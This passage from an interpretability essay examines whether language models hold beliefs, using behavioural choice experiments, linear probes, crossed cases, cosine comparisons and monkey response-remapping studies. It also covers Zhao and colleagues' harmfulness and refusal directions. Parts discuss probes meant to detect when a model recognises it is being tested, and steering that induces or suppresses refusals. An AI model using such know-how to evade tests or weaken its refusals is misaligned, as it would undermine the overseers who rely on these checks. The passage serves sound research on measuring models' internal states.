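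A more serious worry is that suppositions could count as beliefs too. While a model writes a novel in which Napoleon wins at Waterloo, "Napoleon won" may guide the dialogue, the dates and the maps. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that beliefs, unlike suppositions, are defective when false. Someone who falsely believes that they are the head chef at a French restaurant has a defective belief, but there is nothing wrong with imagining it. Like Williams, they think that training that rewards truthfulness can make a model's states subject to this standard, while pre-training alone generally does not. An experimenter can test part of the difference by giving the model a history exam after the novel. "Napoleon won" should stop guiding the model's answers if it was only a supposition, whereas a belief should carry over.

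### Inferring a belief from choices

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside models partly because they doubt that behaviour can reveal stable beliefs. To find out whether a person thinks P is more likely than Q, an economist can ask them to pick one and offer a dollar if it turns out to be true. A language model can't receive the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care. Smolin and Wilder (2026) nonetheless use behaviour to study beliefs in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. Like the record-player test, their method relies on beliefs being distinct from the goals they combine with, so a belief should stay fixed when the payoffs change.

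Suppose someone puts the chance of rain at 30%. They lose 1 point for the bother of carrying an umbrella, whatever the weather. They lose 10 points if they get wet before a job interview, but only 2 if they get wet on a casual walk.

| Occasion | Choice | Payoff if it rains | Payoff if it stays dry | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | carry | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Interview | leave | −10 | 0 | −3 |
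| Walk | carry | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Walk | leave | −2 | 0 | −0.6 |

The person believes the chance of rain is 30% both times, but carries the umbrella to the interview and leaves it at home for the walk. If the person loses *L* points by getting wet, carrying is better whenever the chance of rain is above 1/*L*, so the threshold is 10% for the interview and 50% for the walk. An observer who knows the payoffs can infer from these two choices that the belief is between 10% and 50%. If the person also carries the umbrella when the loss is 4 points, but not when it is 3, the belief is between 25% and 33%. A fixed habit of carrying umbrellas would not produce these switches.

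Smolin and Wilder did this with nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. The models judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would give the higher result. Each area had 500 cases, and each case came with 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, and the other thirteen asked for a decision. One of the thirteen gave no further instructions. The rest told the model to act above a stated probability, stated how much worse one kind of error was than the other, or offered a bet. A bet that wins *r* points if the event occurs and loses 1 otherwise is worth taking when *pr* > 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* > 1/(*r* + 1). The researchers used *r* = 2, 4, 9 and 19, which gives thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%, and used the same thresholds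 for the other two kinds of prompt.

They then assumed that each case has a single hidden number *z*, the degree of belief, and that the probability of a "yes" to decision prompt *j* follows

$$\log\frac{P_j}{1-P_j} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

Here *z* depends only on the case, and α and β depend only on the prompt, so the equation separates the belief from the decision rule. The simple form matters because, with a flexible enough formula, a single number could encode any behaviour.

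To test the assumption, Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* for new cases from the three likelihood answers and predicted the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions put 80–95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60–90% of the variance. Weaker models did much worse. Using two hidden numbers per case did not detectably improve the predictions. For the strongest models, the predictions also remained accurate when the researchers fitted the equation to two framings in two subject areas and tested it on the remaining framing in the remaining area. This result is harder to explain by separate habits for each kind of prompt.

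Weaker models often applied the rules badly. For example, many required a higher probability before acting if the prompt described the action as a bet. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such a model may still have a degree of belief but not reliably convert it into the probabilities the instructions mention. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds among the three models whose thresholds they plotted.

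When Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reasoned about the same case from scratch several times, about half the variation in their probabilities came from which reasoning they had just written. Part of the belief therefore belongs to one run of the model rather than to the model in general. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gave models a stake in their reports by telling them that their probability of a diagnosis would be scored with a squared-error penalty. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 changed their answers about as much as they did between repeats of the same question, while Llama 4 Scout changed its answers substantially more. Yamin and colleagues also found that, in every combination of model and medical task, a model's decision helped predict the true diagnosis even after accounting for its stated probability. The stated probabilities therefore left out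 something that guided the decisions, though not much for the strongest models.

### Whether anything inside corresponds to it

None of this shows that the model contains a state for *z*. It might estimate a patient's risk twice, in two unconnected parts of the network, and use one estimate for the screening decision and the other for the stated probability. If both estimates were sensible, they would agree and an observer would infer a single belief, but editing either estimate would change only one of the outputs. A formula that predicts a model's choices also may not match the model's own account of them. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) fitted simple weights to models' choices between drugs, policies and software. The weights predicted 80% of new choices, but the model named the same decisive attribute as the weights only 61% of the time.

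Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. They reply that attributing beliefs is useful because it predicts behaviour in new settings. Some philosophers, known as *interpretationists*, go further and hold that having a belief is nothing more than being predictable in this way, in which case two agreeing estimates could amount to one belief. Herrmann and Levinstein also acknowledge that people explained each other's behaviour by beliefs long before anyone could look inside a brain. Appealing to prediction is a reasonable way to answer whether a model has beliefs, but it is little help to a researcher who wants to know what a given direction represents, beyond providing something definite to look for.

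Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, combined the two approaches, using multiple-choice questions that a model could decline to answer. They told GPT-4o to abstain below a stated confidence and varied that threshold from 0 to 100%. The model's confidence, measured earlier without an option to abstain, predicted its choices about as strongly as the threshold did. They then steered Gemma 3 27B from low to high confidence, and abstentions fell from 66.5% to 7.0%. By their analysis, 67% of the effect came through changed confidence and 26% through a changed decision rule. That split is less informative than it looks, because their measure of confidence subtracts the probability of the "abstain" option. Gemma picks the most probable option, so the measure comes close to restating the choice it is supposed to explain. Steering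 along a direction that only lowered the probability of "abstain" would also register as a gain in confidence.

Smolin and Wilder's matched prompts would allow a sharper test. Suppose a model follows its instructions well and puts a patient's risk of kidney disease at 30%, and an edit lowers that belief to 15%. The model should stop recommending screening at the 20% threshold, but still recommend it at 5% and 10% and still advise against it at 33.3%. Its choices on the matched bets should change in the same pattern, and its stated probability should fall by half. Weakening a disposition to recommend screening would instead make that recommendation less likely at every threshold, without changing the bets or the stated probability.

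## What a probe can and cannot show

To run that test, an experimenter must first find the state that holds the model's estimate of the patient's risk, usually with a probe. If a probe predicts the estimate accurately, the activations contain information about it, but the model may not use that information. Since a high estimate usually comes with a recommendation to screen, the probe may also be detecting the recommendation instead of the estimate.

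### Readable but unused

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that adds three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*. Its first unit holds *i* + *j*, its second holds *i* + *j* + *k*, its third holds *k*, and the output copies the second. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe can read *i* + *j* from the first unit without error, but the output would still be 9 if an experimenter set that unit to 0 or 100.

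Trained networks also contain what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as "leftover" information from earlier processing. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested vision transformers, which process image patches much as a language model processes tokens, on a counting task. In the last layer, probes read the count accurately from the patches showing the objects, but replacing the activations at those patches no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them did change the answer, although probes recovered little about the count there, which shows that a probe can also miss a state that affects the output.

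Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the mismatch between what a truth probe reads in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and what affects the model's answers. They showed the model factual statements and told it to give the wrong answer, "True" or "False". They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks an activation into a sum of simpler components called features. They ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe's weights, and again by how strongly the model's answer responded to a small change in each. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing 16 features that ranked high in both flipped 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing 16 random ones flipped 1%. When the researchers chose features on half the statements and tested them on the other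 half, the first two figures were closer, at 12% and 8.5%, so the features specific to the probe do have some effect.

In one test on 800 statements, 90 of the model's answers flipped, 86 of them from "True" to "False". Tiwari and colleagues explain this as a loss of evidence for "True". But the model had been told to lie, and a model that follows that instruction should answer "True" more often once it stops judging statements to be true. The flips therefore look more like a weakened tendency to say "True". The prediction that a lying model would say "True" more often is not firm here, because this model gave wrong answers to only about 60% of the statements to begin with.

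After a probe finds a property, researchers can delete it and see whether behaviour changes, as *Amnesic Probing* (2020) did with linguistic properties. If nothing changes, the result is hard to interpret. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) points out that a network may hold two copies of the same information, and the probe may have found the one that later layers don't use. The deletion may also be incomplete. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues erased the background of bird photographs from one layer of an image model, using a method that prevents linear probes from reading it. A more flexible probe still read the background almost perfectly, and linear probes could read it again two layers later.

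### Crossed cases

Even if the model uses what the probe reads, the probe may be reading a disposition to act. Suppose a chat model receives 1,000 requests and responds as follows.

| | Model refuses | Model complies |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 450 | 50 |
| Harmless request | 50 | 450 |

The 100 requests that are harmful but answered, or harmless but refused, are *crossed cases*. A probe that reads only the coming refusal labels a request harmful whenever the model is about to refuse it. It labels 450 harmful requests and 450 harmless ones correctly, so it scores 90% on harmfulness overall, but it scores 0% on the crossed cases. A probe that reads the model's judgment of harmfulness scores 100% both overall and on the crossed cases, provided that the model judges every request correctly.

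Training can even favour the wrong probe. If the judgment is so faint that a probe reading it alone gets 85% right in every cell of the table, the refusal probe scores five points higher. It gets 90% because 10% of requests are crossed. In general, it scores 1 − ρ, where ρ is the fraction of crossed requests.

Researchers often discard the examples that would help show whether a direction represents harm or refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) describes filtering out harmful instructions that the model seemed unlikely to refuse and harmless ones that it seemed likely to refuse. This is a reasonable way to get clean examples of refusal, but harm and refusal almost always occur together in the remaining data. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) follows the same general method with 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts. It calls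 the difference between their mean activations a refusal direction, although "harm direction" would describe the vector equally well.

In *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested how the proportion of crossed cases affects probe accuracy. In one task, probes read from GPT-2's activations whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. In training, 95% of plural subjects came with a relative clause and 95% of singular ones came without, leaving 5% crossed cases. The researchers then tested the probes on sets with 5%, 50% and 95% crossed cases. A probe that read only the relative clause would score 95%, 50% and 5%. The difference-of-means probe scored 93.3%, 50.0% and 6.0%, so it was reading almost only the relative clause. For harmful requests in Gemma-2B, where the accompanying property was how directly the user phrased the request, the difference-of-means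 probe scored 94.7%, 69.3% and 44.0%, which suggests it was reading a mixture of harmfulness and phrasing.

Steering would not have exposed the mistake. On the GPT-2 set where the difference of means classified 6% of subjects correctly, adding it to the activations still shifted the model's choice of verb more than any other method tested did.

Karlekar and colleagues propose using the same training examples, but also labeling each one by its kind of sentence or request. Their method fits one direction shared by both kinds, plus a separate correction for each. When 95% of the test cases were crossed, the shared direction scored 84.5% on grammar in GPT-2 and 81.5% on harm in Gemma-2B. On a new dataset of harmful and harmless requests, it scored 79.7% in Gemma-2B, against 66.5% for the best alternative. A few crossed cases can therefore be enough for training, but not reliably. In Qwen2.5-7B,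 the shared direction scored only 45–52% on harm when most of the test cases were crossed.

Researchers can also write crossed cases themselves. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this for probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Such probes are usually trained on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, so nearly every test in their training data has a benchmark's layout. Devbunova added conversational test items and ordinary requests rewritten as benchmark questions. The table gives the percentage of each kind that a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as a test.

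| Prompt | Usual training | Training with crossed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test item | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary chat request | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary request in benchmark layout | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe was detecting the layout. It is less certain that the retrained probe detects "this is a test". All the conversational test items came from one collection of dialogues, which a probe could learn to recognise. The retrained probe also classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as ordinary use rather than as tests.

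### The same judgment in another task

Chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests or accept harmful ones, and Zhao and colleagues used these crossed cases to separate harmfulness from refusal. But a model that refuses a harmless request may have misjudged it as harmful. Its judgment and action then agree, and a probe that reads the judgment will also classify the request as harmful. A probe's failure on such cases therefore does not prove that it reads only refusal.

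A safer test is to change which action the model's judgment leads to. Suppose the researcher takes the probe from the chat task and applies it, without retraining, while the model sorts the same 1,000 requests for an archive and refuses none. A probe that tracks refusal now labels every request harmless and scores 50%, while one that tracks the judgment is as accurate as before. If the researcher instead asks the model to hand over the harmful requests and withhold the harmless ones, and the model does so, the probe that tracks refusal scores 0%.

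A probe's success in the new task is more informative than its failure. The new instructions may change how the model encodes the judgment, in which case even a probe that had been reading the judgment correctly would stop working. Training one probe on both tasks and testing it on a third would help distinguish this kind of failure from that of a probe that had been reading the action instead.

Ying and colleagues built a test of this kind for truth. They told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user then expects false statements, so the researchers labeled true ones as lies. They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random honest example above a random lie, where guessing scores 0.5. On these labels, a probe that detects literal truth should score near 0, and one that detects whether the model is meeting expectations should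 score near 1. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored about 0.55, which fits neither description. A probe trained on all the datasets together also did well on these statements. It can't have been detecting literal truth alone, because the same true sentence counts as honest in the ordinary data and as a lie here.

### Controls against simpler mistakes

A probe may also succeed for reasons unrelated to judgments or actions. A probe with several thousand weights and a hundred examples can separate almost any two groups, including random ones. Some researchers therefore shuffle the labels and repeat the procedure to see how well the probe does when there is nothing to find. Others also train the probe on a meaningless task. The gap between its accuracy on the real task and on the meaningless one is called its *selectivity* (*Language Models as Models of Language*, 2024).

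In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) applied the shuffling control to published scores for directions that supposedly show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Directions built from shuffled labels reached 70–116% of the published scores. This is partly because the scoring method takes the best layer and ignores the direction's sign, so even a meaningless direction usually scores well above zero.

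A *word-count baseline* measures how well a classifier does using only the words of the prompt, without the model's activations. Noël found that word counts separated the test prompts from the ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.993, and did equally well on a widely used set of harmful and harmless instructions. A high probe score on either set is therefore weak evidence that the probe has found anything beyond vocabulary.

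Better data can remove the advantage a probe gets from memorising words. If the researcher writes each label in several ways and tests the probe only on a phrasing absent from training, memorised words help little. If every prompt also ends with the same text, the last activation can differ between prompts only because of the text before that ending.

These controls help show that the probe detects something the model computes from the meaning of the text. But the model also uses that meaning to compute whether to refuse, so a probe that detects only the upcoming refusal can pass all of these controls.

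### What the sender wants

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, used all of these controls to study whether a language model represents what people want, recognition or an evaluation, when they share something they have made. Both messages in a pair present the same object, such as a birdhouse, and close with the same words. They differ only in the opening, where one sender is proud of the work and the other asks the model to be blunt about its flaws. Kwon used 60 objects and eight phrasings of each wish, and always tested the probe on a phrasing left out of its training.

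In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a probe on the activation just before the reply identified the wish 74% of the time at layer 6, 94% at layer 18 and 100% at layer 24. Word counts alone gave 48% accuracy, and probes with shuffled labels never exceeded 61% at these layers. The probe also reached 100% in five other models.

The probe might be detecting requests, since only the second sender makes one. Kwon therefore rewrote the first kind of message to ask the model simply to celebrate, and probes still scored about 90–100% in four models, compared with 69% for word counts. In another version, the sender never stated the wish but mentioned, for example, that the object was a birthday present or was going into a portfolio. Probes scored 87–95%, compared with 65% for word counts. Probes also scored 99% on the original messages in two models that had not yet been trained as assistants, so the difference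 they detect does not depend on an assistant's habits of replying.

Qwen2.5-3B did not reliably act on the difference, much as some vision-language models fail to act on a belief that a probe can read. When recognition was wanted, the model provided it only 65% of the time and otherwise offered unrequested feedback. Two other models behaved similarly, while the remaining three provided recognition 82–93% of the time.

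The unwanted feedback provides crossed cases. Across the models, senders who asked for criticism got feedback 63–80% of the time. A probe that detected only whether Qwen2.5-3B was about to give feedback would therefore have identified the sender's wish at most about 73% of the time, well below the 100% that Kwon found. This is good evidence that the probe was not just detecting the coming reply. It might still have been detecting one influence on the reply, such as a tendency towards warm acknowledgement that sometimes loses out to the model's habit of offering help.

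Kwon then tried to steer the model with the difference of means at layer 24, where the probe was most accurate. This failed, and strengthening it tended to produce more unwanted feedback. Kwon switched to the probe's weights and searched for a layer where they worked. Added at layer 30 of 36, the weights raised the share of replies that honoured the wish for recognition from 65% to 82%, and to 98% at twice the strength. Three human raters who did not know which replies came from the steered model confirmed the improvement.

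In Kwon's interpretation, the model represents the sender's wish but often fails to use it in the reply, and steering connects the two. Several results suggest that the steered direction is at least partly action-like. Strengthening the difference at layer 24 did not help, as it should have if later layers used it as a judgment of what the sender wants. Steering began to work only at layer 28, where words of acknowledgement also became likely as the start of the reply. However, Kwon notes that many features become readable at earlier layers than those where steering on them has an effect. Kwon also changed the layer and the type of direction together, so it is unclear which change made steering work.

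Steering towards recognition also overrode explicit requests for criticism. At the strength that restored recognition, requested feedback fell from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model, from 80% to 12% in another, and from 68% to 42% in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering could have this effect by directly suppressing feedback or by making the model represent the sender as wanting praise, so the result does not show whether the representation is action-like or belief-like.

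In Qwen2.5-7B, the effect was just as strong after Kwon deleted the first sentence of every reply, so steering did more than trigger an opening such as "Congratulations". But random directions could produce nearly as large an effect. Across 24 messages, steering Qwen2.5-3B towards evaluation produced 14 more replies with feedback than steering it towards recognition, only slightly more than the largest difference from 48 random directions, which was 13. For a separate contrast between wanting support and wanting help, probes could tell which one the person wanted, but steering did no better than random directions.

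Kwon did not ask the steered model what the sender wanted. Asking would have helped to tell whether steering changed the model's judgment or pushed it away from giving feedback.

### What a cosine between directions shows

Kwon's main evidence that the direction is not just a control for feedback is geometrical. A second direction, fitted to whether the replies contained feedback, was nearly perpendicular to the steered one. The usual measure is the *cosine*,

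$$\cos(w, v) = \frac{w \cdot v}{\lVert w \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Kwon found cosines of 0.09 to 0.13 in three models, and 0.01 to 0.09 for random directions. Similarly, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between harm and refusal directions in GPT-OSS and describes the two as separately encoded.

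Low cosines are common even between directions for the same thing. Noël's directions for test recognition had an average cosine of 0.37 when built from differently worded prompts, and 0.9995 when built from prompts with the same wording but different examples. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), probes trained to read an object's orientation from two sets of images had a cosine of at most 0.20.

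In the two-unit network, the probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 0.5) give every unedited request the same score, although their weights are perpendicular. More generally, *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) uses points on a sphere to prove that perpendicular readings need not be statistically independent. If the sphere has radius 1, a point at height 0.9 can be at most 0.44 from the vertical axis, so its height restricts its horizontal position.

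Probe weights are especially hard to compare because they partly serve to cancel noise. *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016) explains that a classifier of brain recordings may give weight to a sensor that picks up only heartbeats, because it can then subtract the heartbeats from the other sensors. Suppose one number in an activation is *s* + 3*n*, where *s* is the property of interest and *n* is an unrelated fluctuation, and another is *n*. The weights (1, −3) recover *s* exactly, although the larger weight is on a number that contains no information about *s*. The difference of means is (1, 0), and its cosine with the probe is only 0.32. For this reason, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, built their steering directions from average activations instead of probe weights.

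*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much the choice between probe weights and differences of means matters. It treats near-perpendicular probe weights as confirmation that a model represents six aspects of its own thinking independently, but a single component accounts for 68–97% of the variance among the corresponding differences of means.

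Later layers can also connect directions that are perpendicular at the layer where the researcher measures them. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that intervening on one refusal direction changed how strongly the activations expressed another, perpendicular one.

A better comparison takes into account how the activations actually vary. Ying and colleagues used a cosine weighted by their covariance matrix Σ:

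$$\cos_\Sigma(w, v) = \frac{w^\top \Sigma\, v}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}\,\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma\, v}}$$

This measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the data. For the two perpendicular probes in the two-unit network, it is 1. Across the truth datasets, it explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on another. The ordinary cosine explained 56%.

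The weighted cosine still depends on which examples the researcher collects. Suppose one probe reads harm perfectly and another reads refusal perfectly. Their weighted cosine is 0.8 on the 1,000 requests in the table but 0 on a set with 250 requests in each cell, although the model and both probes are the same.

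## Changing which response goes with which judgment

A set with 250 requests in each cell is hard to collect because a well-trained chat model seldom refuses harmless requests or fulfils harmful ones. A researcher can instead change the task, as in the example of sorting requests for an archive. This method, *response remapping*, changes which response expresses a given judgment, so that judgment and response no longer vary together.

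Neuroscientists developed the method because a monkey has to move to report what it sees. If it always looks to the right when it sees dots drifting right, any brain activity that predicts the judgment "rightward" also predicts the eye movement.

### Separating a monkey's judgment from its movement

Suppose one rule tells the monkey to look the way the dots drift, and another tells it to look the opposite way. Write rightward judgments and movements as +1, leftward ones as −1, the first rule as +1 and the second as −1. Then

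$$\text{movement} = \text{rule} \times \text{judgment}$$

Under the first rule alone, movement and judgment match on every trial. If the experimenter picks the rule at random on each trial, they match only half the time, and a neuron that tracks only the movement predicts the judgment no better than chance. The experimenter can also withhold the rule until the dots disappear, so that the monkey can form a judgment before it knows which movement to plan.

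In 2003, Gold and Shadlen compared a fixed link between judgment and eye movement with an unpredictable one. In one task, the monkey knew which eye movement would report each direction of motion. In the other, it reported each direction by looking at a target of a particular colour, but did not know beforehand where that target would appear. During the judgment, the researchers stimulated the frontal eye field, a region that controls eye movements, and measured the movement this evoked. The evoked movement bent towards the choice the monkey was forming in the first task, but showed little sign of the choice in the second.

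Wang, Montanède and colleagues (2019), in *Macaque dorsal premotor cortex exhibits decision-related activity*, made a similar comparison for arm movements. Two monkeys judged which of two colours dominated a checkerboard and reached for the target of that colour. The targets always appeared in the same two places, but their colours swapped at random. When the targets came first, activity in the dorsal premotor cortex, which helps to plan reaches, changed faster for clearer checkerboards. When the checkerboard came first, virtually none of the roughly 600 recorded units distinguished between the dominant colours while the monkeys waited for the targets. Once the targets appeared, the units responded according to the direction of the reach. An experimenter who ran only the targets-first version might mistake the activity for a developing judgment of colour.

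That absence is informative only if the monkeys had already judged the colour while they waited. One monkey probably had, because with the hardest checkerboards it took 583 milliseconds to start reaching when the checkerboard came second, but only 350 when it came first. The other monkey was slower when the checkerboard came first, and the colour difference it needed to judge reliably rose from 10.4% to 41.9%, so it is less clear what that monkey had decided before it saw the targets.

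Charlton and Goris (2024), in *Abstract deliberation by visuomotor neurons in prefrontal cortex*, trained two monkeys to judge whether a pattern leaned clockwise or counterclockwise. The monkeys answered by looking at whichever of two targets leaned the same way, and the targets changed places at random. In a prefrontal area that helps select eye movements, the activity of many units predicted both the judgment and the movement, and units that strongly predicted one tended to strongly predict the other. But the lean that a unit preferred had no obvious relationship to the eye movement it preferred, so the two signals could still be separate across the population.

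Charlton and Goris combined the activity of many units into one dimension for the judgment and another for the movement. Judgment activity began to rise within 150 milliseconds of the pattern's appearance, and it appeared to rise before movement activity in 88 of 116 averaged trajectories. On correct trials, judgment activity rose further for clearer patterns, while movement activity looked much the same regardless of clarity. The order was similar for patterns that did not lean at all, where trials differed in what the monkey chose but not in what it saw. The evidence that the judgment comes first is weaker in one of the two monkeys, for which a model where judgment and plan develop together fitted 8 of 13 recordings better.

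Few if any neurons in this area represent only the judgment, although the judgment has its own dimension in the population's activity. The same could be true of a language model, so finding that judgment and action share units does not show that they share a direction. As a counterpart to the switch over time, a model might represent a judgment at one token position and a plan for its reply a few positions later.

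### Delaying the report

Postponing a movement is a weaker manipulation than changing the rule that links judgments to responses. In *Decision formation in parietal cortex transcends a fixed frame of reference* (So and Shadlen, 2022), monkeys judged the direction of moving dots with both choice targets in view, but had to make other eye movements before answering. The study recorded from 832 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), which helps to plan eye movements. Each LIP neuron responds to one region of space relative to where the monkey is looking. Neurons whose region contained a choice target tracked the growing evidence for that target, even though the monkey's next eye movement would go elsewhere. When the monkey's gaze shifted, these neurons stopped representing the decision, and neurons whose regions now contained the target began to represent it.

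In another version, the dots moved in two brief pulses, one before and one after the monkey shifted its gaze. The first pulse left a signal that was carried by different neurons after the shift, and the second pulse updated it there. The monkey never moved its eyes directly from its original gaze position to the target, so the first neurons were not simply holding a plan for that movement.

Each direction of motion still went with a particular target from the beginning of the trial. The signal may have represented a goal, "look at that target", which the monkey could reach from various starting points. On Ward's account, that would make it a directive representation and not a trigger. It need not also have described the motion. Testing whether it did would require changing which target went with which direction. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent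 of motor actions* (2025) cites experiments in which LIP neurons encoded the judgment when the monkey could not predict its response.

Collecting two reports can also separate the moment of commitment to a decision from the movement that expresses the choice. In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (So, Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2026), monkeys looked at a neutral target to signal that they had finished deciding, and only later looked at one of two choice targets to give their answer.

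### Silencing an area that tracks decisions

Remapping shows what a signal tracks, but not whether the judgment depends on it. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) temporarily silenced two brain areas while monkeys judged the direction of moving dots. Activity in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) correlated strongly with the monkeys' decisions, but silencing LIP left their performance intact. Silencing the middle temporal area, which processes motion, badly impaired performance, even though activity there correlated only weakly with the decisions. UT Austin's summary of the work, *Dr Alex Huk publishes in Nature*, suggests that decision-related signals may sometimes reflect secondary processes.

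Silencing LIP does change behaviour in other tasks. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* (Christopoulos, Kagan and Andersen, 2018) reports that when monkeys chose freely between two equally rewarded targets, silencing LIP on one side of the brain reduced choices of the target on the opposite side by 23–36% for eye movements and 11–12% for reaches. So LIP contributes to selecting a target, particularly with the eyes, even if it isn't needed for judging motion.

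Performance may also have stayed intact because the rest of the brain made up for the loss. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation* reports that silencing the area does impair such decisions, but that the brain then compensates on two time scales. An experimenter who tested only after the compensation would wrongly conclude that the area had never mattered. The same problem arises in language models when a researcher deletes one copy of some information and later layers use another.

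### Crossed cases at two token positions

In a chat model, refusal corresponds to the monkey's eye movement. Before changing the response, Zhao and colleagues examined the model's mistakes. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt. The chat format inserts a few fixed tokens between these positions, such as a marker that closes the user's turn. The entire request is therefore available to the model at both positions, and the second allows more computation without adding information about the request.

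At each position, they formed one cluster from harmful requests that the model refused and another from harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which cluster the crossed cases resembled. One of their measures compares cosines with the two cluster averages:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmful, refused}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmless, answered}})$$

A positive score means that the activation *h* lies closer to the harmful, refused cluster. If the score reflects harmfulness, it should be high for harmful requests that the model answered and low for harmless requests that it refused. If the score reflects refusal, the opposite should hold.

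Zhao and colleagues found that crossed cases tended to group with others of the same harmfulness at the end of the request, and with others that received the same response at the end of the prompt. They also examined neighbouring tokens, but only the request's last token sorted both kinds of crossed case by harmfulness in every model.

A model that refuses a harmless request may have come to misjudge it as harmful between the two positions. The activation at the end of the prompt would then resemble those of refused requests while still representing harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and they needed a further experiment to test whether the model judges the request at one position and decides on its response at the other.

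The evidence from the end of the request has a second weakness. Harmful requests tend to share vocabulary, so the clusters there may partly reflect subject matter. Zhao and colleagues also found that the direction for harmfulness varied more across categories of risk than the direction for refusal did, which fits this reading. A single, general judgment of "harmful" should vary less. A representation of the request's subject, such as "this concerns weapons", would still be descriptive, but it would not be a judgment that the request could hurt someone.

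The clusters have a practical use either way. Zhao and colleagues used the chat model's own activations to classify requests as harmful or harmless, and compared the results with those of a separate model trained to detect harmful content. Their method was especially good at recognising harmless requests that the chat model had wrongly refused. A monitor that tracked only refusal would classify these requests as harmful.

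### Two directions that both produce refusal

Zhao and colleagues then computed a direction at each position. The *harmfulness direction*, taken at the end of the request, is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. The *refusal direction*, taken at the end of the prompt, separates refused from accepted requests. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1, though two directions that represent the same thing can also have a low cosine similarity.

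Steering did not separate the two directions at first. In Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3, adding either one to the model's activations on harmless requests could make it refuse. As with *j* and *d* in the two-unit network, telling them apart therefore required a different output.

The researchers obtained that different output with a *reply inversion task*. They placed the request in a sentence beginning "User wants to", followed it with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. In an ordinary chat, "Certainly" is a typical way to begin helping and "No" a typical way to begin refusing. In the reply inversion task, a model that judges the request harmful should use the agreeable word. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with cases like these:

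| Request | Answer without steering | Edit | Answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | add the harmfulness direction | "Certainly" |
| Harmless | "No" | add the refusal direction | "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | subtract the harmfulness direction | "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | add the refusal direction | "No" |

This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction changes how the model represents the request. Adding the direction to a harmless request produces refusals in a chat and "Certainly" in the reply inversion task. A direction that only made refusing words more likely, or only agreeable ones, would not produce both. The direction might still change what the model takes the request to be about, rather than how harmful it takes the request to be, since a model that represents a cake recipe as partly about explosives also has good reason to answer "Certainly".

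### Why an unchanged "No" is weak evidence

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction elicits refusals without reversing the model's judgment. Their evidence for harmless requests is that the answer generally stays "No". But "No" is both the correct answer for a harmless request and a word used to refuse, so if the refusal direction simply makes "No" more likely, the answer will stay the same whatever happens to the judgment.

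An unchanged answer can also hide a large change in probability. Suppose the model gives "Certainly" a probability of 1% and "No" 99%. The log odds of "Certainly" are log(0.01/0.99), or about −4.6. If steering raises them by 4, the probability of "Certainly" rises to about 36%. "No" is still the more probable answer, so an experimenter who counts only changed answers records no effect.

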